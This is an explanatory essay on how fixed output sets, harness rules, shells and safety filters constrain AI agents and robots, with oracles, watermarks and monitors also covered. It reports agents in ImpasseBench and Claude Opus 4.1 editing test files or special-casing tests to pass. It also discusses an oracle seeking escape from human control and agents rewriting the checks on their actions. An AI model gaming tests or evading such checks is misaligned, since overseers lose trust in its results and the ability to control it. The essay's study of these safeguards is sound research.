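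In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured an agent's assessment of the evidence separately from its decision to stop. Agents answered HotpotQA questions using a search tool that the researchers could set to return irrelevant paragraphs. Each agent could take up to eight actions and answer at any point. After each search, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question did not affect the run.

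When the search tool failed, all seven agents labelled 97% to 100% of its results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions at that point, but got 114 right when the harness forced it to answer.

The original prompt left out the limit on actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have been reasonable. When Zhang and colleagues added this information, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. They also did not stop in response to a running count of useless results.

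A rule in the harness worked better. After five useless results in a row, it removed every tool except the one for giving an answer, so the model could not run another useless search. This smaller vocabulary raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The evidence on training is limited. Search-R1, which learned to search through reinforcement learning, used its whole budget on 45% of questions when the search tool failed, and it was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. Search-R1 is a single model whose training rewarded correct answers, so the result is little evidence about training that rewards timely stopping. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at declining tasks, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks but worse at declining them.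 These differences are consistent with training having a large effect, though the developers changed many things between versions.

### How a shell changes the vocabulary

An agent can do far more than its number of tools suggests. A tool such as `bash` accepts any command as text, and a model with a byte-complete vocabulary can write any command. An agent with `bash` but no tool for renaming files can therefore still rename them. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible strings of 1,000 bytes, and although most are not valid commands, the rest include programs that can copy files, edit code or contact other computers.

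A shell lets an agent express nearly any action that its account can perform on that computer. The remaining limits come from permissions, network access and the machine itself. In one ImpasseBench run, Gemini 3.5 Flash could write any command, but the operating system blocked it from changing files that belonged to the administrator. More training could not have given its account that permission, but it could have taught the model to exploit a security flaw, if there was one, so such a limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

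A shell can also let an agent change the software that interprets or checks its actions. In some ImpasseBench runs, the source code was locked, so the agent altered a test file to make the tests run a substitute program. We can therefore assume the decoder is frozen only in the parts of the system that the agent cannot modify.

Zhong and colleagues tried this kind of restriction by making the tests read-only. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by writing programs that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also made agents worse at legitimate tasks.

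By sending a person a free-text message, an agent can also get something done that it cannot do itself. An agent without permission to unlock a folder can ask an administrator to do it, but the request works only if somebody reads it and agrees. The message also has to include useful details. In ImpasseBench, a language model judged that 35.7% of the tickets did not fully describe the agent's progress, although nearly all named the fault and the help needed.

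### Ending a conversation

Unlike the quit action, an option to end a conversation cannot be replaced by text. In an ordinary chat program, a model can refuse a request, say goodbye or write a very short reply, but the user can still send another message, and the program will call the model again. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) point out in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* that a model had to keep responding even after stating a wish to leave. Post-training can change what the model writes, but it cannot make the program close the conversation.

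Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes how the company let these two models end a conversation in its chat program. When the model calls a tool named `end_conversation`, the program stops accepting new messages in that conversation. The user can still start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message to create a new branch.

Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case AI models have welfare that matters morally, which it considers highly uncertain. Claude may use the feature only as a last resort in persistently abusive or harmful conversations, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Claude should not use it if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. By November 2026 the feature also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless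 Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes the feature as the main way to enforce a new rule against such abuse.

A model that has a tool must still choose when to use it. A reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to trigger Claude's tool for ending conversations, but Claude kept chatting. This may have been intended, since the tool is meant for extreme cases.

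How often a model leaves a conversation also depends on how developers offer the option. Ensign and colleagues had three open-weight models continue real conversations and gave them one of three ways to leave: a tool, a special piece of text, or a regularly inserted question about whether they wanted to continue. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers estimate a true range of 0.06% to 7% after adjusting for false positives from the inserted question and for the fact that the models were continuing conversations other models had begun.

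## Using a fixed output set as a safeguard

If every trajectory on a driving planner's list stays below 50 kilometres per hour, no fine-tuning of the planner can make it choose a faster one. The limit that stops post-training from supplying a missing output also stops it from introducing a harmful one. Let H be the set of harmful outputs, R the reachable set, g the frozen decoder and S the token sequence the model emits. If R and H have no member in common, then for any upstream weights

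P(g(S) ∈ H) = 0

If every output in the fixed set is safe, the model cannot produce an unsafe one, even if someone trains it to do harm. Ordinary tests of a model's behaviour cannot give this assurance, because they cover only the weights tested. The assurance does not hold if even one output is harmful. If one of 8,192 trajectories is harmful, a planner choosing at random would pick it about 0.01% of the time, but a badly trained planner could pick it every time.

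The argument needs four premises:

1. The decoder stays frozen.
2. Every output passes through the decoder.
3. A single output is enough to judge whether harm occurs.
4. Somebody has checked the whole reachable set.

### Testing the premises

A decoder with frozen weights can still produce new outputs if it receives information besides the fixed tokens. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS passes hidden states to its speech decoder, so upstream training can create new sounds. A software agent with shell access may be able to get around a fixed set of actions by rewriting the program that checks them.

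Disney's attempts to build a safe online chat for children show how the other premises can fail. Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007) recounts a 1990s planning meeting where someone proposed letting children build sentences from a list of safe words. A manager replied that the developers of an earlier children's world had spent weeks on menus of harmless words, and their first 14-year-old tester had produced an obscene sentence within minutes. They had checked the vocabulary but not the reachable set of sentences. A 200-word vocabulary allows about 4 × 10²⁷ strings of twelve words, far too many to read.

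Disney's Toontown later offered new players menus of complete sentences, which its staff could read one by one. To chat freely, two players needed a secret code, which they were supposed to exchange in person. None of the sentences could convey the code, but players could also arrange furniture in a virtual house. They used it to form letters and digits, and their friends confirmed each one by choosing "Okay". The furniture gave players a second output channel that the sentence list did not control.

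Harm can also depend on the situation. Driving straight ahead at 40 kilometres per hour is safe on an empty road but not when a pedestrian is in the way. A developer can check whether the outputs obey a speed limit by inspecting the list alone, but avoiding collisions requires the permitted outputs to change with the surroundings.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward for escaping human control, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. If this oracle can write anything, it will give that answer. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe.

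A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice from 32 options carries at most 5. To build a longer list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that. Nobody knows that length, so cautious designers may have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

Suppose the oracle must say which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week. If the chosen company finishes in place r, the reward is

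(32 − r)/31

or 1 for the best company, 0.97 for the second best and 0 for the worst. One difficulty is that investors may buy whichever share the oracle names and so make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. *Contest*, a call for good questions to put to oracles, accepts that such answers can be self-confirming and relies on the small number of options to limit manipulation.

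However, an output of only a few bits can still cause a lot of damage. Suppose a company asks an oracle which of 32 drugs to manufacture, and one of them has a hidden toxic effect. A random choice would pick that drug about 3% of the time, but a hostile oracle could pick it every time with a five-bit answer. Every option therefore has to be safe to act on as well as safe to read.

Repeated questions can also get around a limit on message length. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before running the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. The designers would have checked 32 answers for each oracle, but not the 1,024 combinations.

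One oracle could do the same over a series of questions, because the list alone protects only against a single harmful answer. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, but post-training can change the oracle's goals.

### Filtering unsafe actions

A robot's set of permitted actions has to change with the situation, so researchers often place a safety filter between the policy and the motors, where it acts as the last stage of the decoder. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three methods. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement performed best in the paper's benchmarks.

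Suppose that in the earlier system, whose state doubles at every step, the controller can choose any action between −D and D, and the system fails if the state goes beyond 10D. A state of 2D is within that limit, but no action can stop it from eventually growing past 10D. The filter must therefore keep the state within D of zero, where a safe next action always exists. If the state is 0.8D and the policy outputs an action of 0, the state would grow to 1.6D. Projection changes the action to −0.6D, which brings the state to exactly D. Replacing the action with −D would instead bring the state to 0.6D.

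*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. When the policy proposes action a in state x, a perfect filter φ replaces it with φ(x, a), which always keeps the agent in Ω. If a would already do so, φ(x, a) = a. An agent that starts in Ω therefore never fails, whatever its policy proposes.

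They also prove that the best policy trained with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, because the filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, and it does not cover how much reward the agent could have earned by taking risks.

On two simulated driving tasks, one filter looked ahead to check that the car could still stop. It allowed no violations in any of the five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

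### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter has to predict what each action will do. Suppose an action causes a crash 1% of the time and the developer tries it 50 times. The developer has about a 60% chance of seeing no crash, and a filter built on the observed rate would then treat the action as perfectly safe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. For a single action with no crashes in 50 trials, the 95% range of its crash probability extends to 7.1%. The paper's filter, called a shield, keeps the risk of breaking a safety rule below a chosen limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

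In six small simulated environments, these shields met the required safety level. Shields based on single estimates often missed it unless they had a lot of data. The cautious shields earned less reward when data were scarce, and sometimes the ranges were too wide to build one. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates.

More data does not help if the environment later changes. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield built on outdated assumptions may block useful actions or keep the agent from ever reaching its goal. Approximating the filter also introduces errors. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the projection because computing it exactly is slow for complex robots, and its guarantee holds only to within the network's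 error.

### What robots gain and lose

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to a pretrained robot policy without retraining the policy. The filter builds a map of free space from depth sensors and adjusts the arm's motion to avoid obstacles. The paper compared this filter with the one from *VLSA* (2025), which protects only the robot's hand, on 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks.

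| Filter | Tasks completed | Attempts without a collision | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Hand only | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

The last column matters because a robot that never moves would avoid every collision. On that measure, the two main filters did about equally well, but the one that protected the whole arm and the held object had a third as many collisions. Its remaining collisions were partly due to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and artefacts in the simulator's physics.

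In one group of tasks, this filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because it kept the robot away from an object the policy was trying to pick up. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this kind of failure by guiding the robot back towards its task after it avoids an obstacle, and reports more collision-free successes than with the hand-only filter.

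*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) comes closer to the original argument. A large model passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network that also reads safety sensors and chooses the action. Software checks the small network for every possible list of numbers, so the result does not depend on the large model's training. For a navigation robot that used a pretrained vision-language-action model, the check certified 91.2% of the possible inputs as safe. The check is statistical and aims for an error rate of at most 0.5% within the certified region. A shield corrects unsafe actions outside that region.

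In simulation, the shield reduced that robot's violations from 2.7% to zero but also cut its success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. The trade-off is worthwhile if avoiding one violation is worth more than about 4.4 completed tasks (11.9/2.7). That is likely if a violation could injure someone, but not if the robot would only brush against a cushion. The other three simulated systems lost at most 2.4 points of success. A physical robot completed 61.1% of its runs with or without the shield, while collisions fell from 27.8% to zero. With only 18 runs, zero collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

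The small network can enforce only rules about things its sensors can measure. A distance sensor can show that a wall is close, but not that a glass is too near the edge of a table. Restrictions can also remove useful options, such as a tool that lets an agent ask a person for help.

### Watermarks in the decoder

A decoder can also add a hidden mark to everything it produces. *The Stable Signature* (2023) does this for diffusion models by fine-tuning the decoder until a separate network can read a chosen k-bit message in the output images, while keeping those images close to the original decoder's. Fine-tuning took one minute on a single GPU, used fewer than 500 images and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

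The watermark is then a fixed trait, like a voice set by a speech decoder. Fine-tuning the generator changes what the images show, but the decoder still adds the watermark. The watermark is less certain to persist than a fixed resolution, because the decoder learned to add it from a limited set of examples. Unusual token combinations from a fine-tuned generator might weaken it.

A detector can tolerate some errors. If it looks for a 32-bit message and requires at least 28 matching bits, an unmarked image with random bits would pass about 1 time in 100,000.

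*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) extends the method to token-based generators. It trains the decoder to imitate a separate watermarking network, and the resulting watermark survived combinations of image edits better than one trained with the loss from *The Stable Signature*. For video, *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) saves computation by fine-tuning only the decoder's last few layers.

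*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) puts the mark in the choice of tokens instead. At each position, the method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the generator favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked image of 256 tokens should contain about 128 green tokens, give or take 8, so 160 would be strong evidence of a watermark. The method also fine-tunes the decoder and a copy of the encoder so that the detector can recover the tokens from the image. The mark is not a fixed trait of the decoder, because it depends on how the system selects tokens.

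A text decoder only joins pieces of text, which leaves little room for a watermark. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark in the language model's output layer instead and reports that it survives later fine-tuning well. Fine-tuning can change that layer, so the watermark's survival is an experimental result rather than a consequence of freezing.

Anyone who can alter the decoder can remove its watermark. An intact watermark can help people trace where an image came from, but it does not prevent the decoder from producing a harmful one.

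### Safe steps that add up to harm

The most serious weakness of a fixed output set is that individually safe outputs can combine to cause harm. For example, an office agent's job may include opening customer records and emailing suppliers. A check on each tool call would allow both actions, even if the agent opened a customer's medical record and then emailed its contents to a supplier.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) makes this objection to tools that check each call against written rules. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) also conclude that developers need to assess whole sequences of actions.

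Checking every sequence of outputs quickly becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. A person who spent one minute on each of 8,192 outputs would finish in about 137 hours. At the same rate, checking every ordered pair would take about 128 years without a break, and an agent may take dozens of actions in a row.

A filter with memory can prevent some of these combinations. It could record that the agent has opened a confidential file and then block emails to anyone outside the company. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build this kind of memory into their shields, which can enforce rules about sequences of events. However, the email rule would also stop an agent that opened a medical record for a good reason from emailing a supplier about an unrelated order. And the filter prevents only the combinations that somebody thought to forbid.

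A monitor that looks for signs of danger may catch combinations that nobody listed. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* describes one, called DART, that reads the agent's hidden states and adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, compared with about 6.7 seconds for simulating possible future actions. But fine-tuning the agent can change those hidden states, so unlike the protection from a fixed output set, DART's protection depends on the upstream weights.
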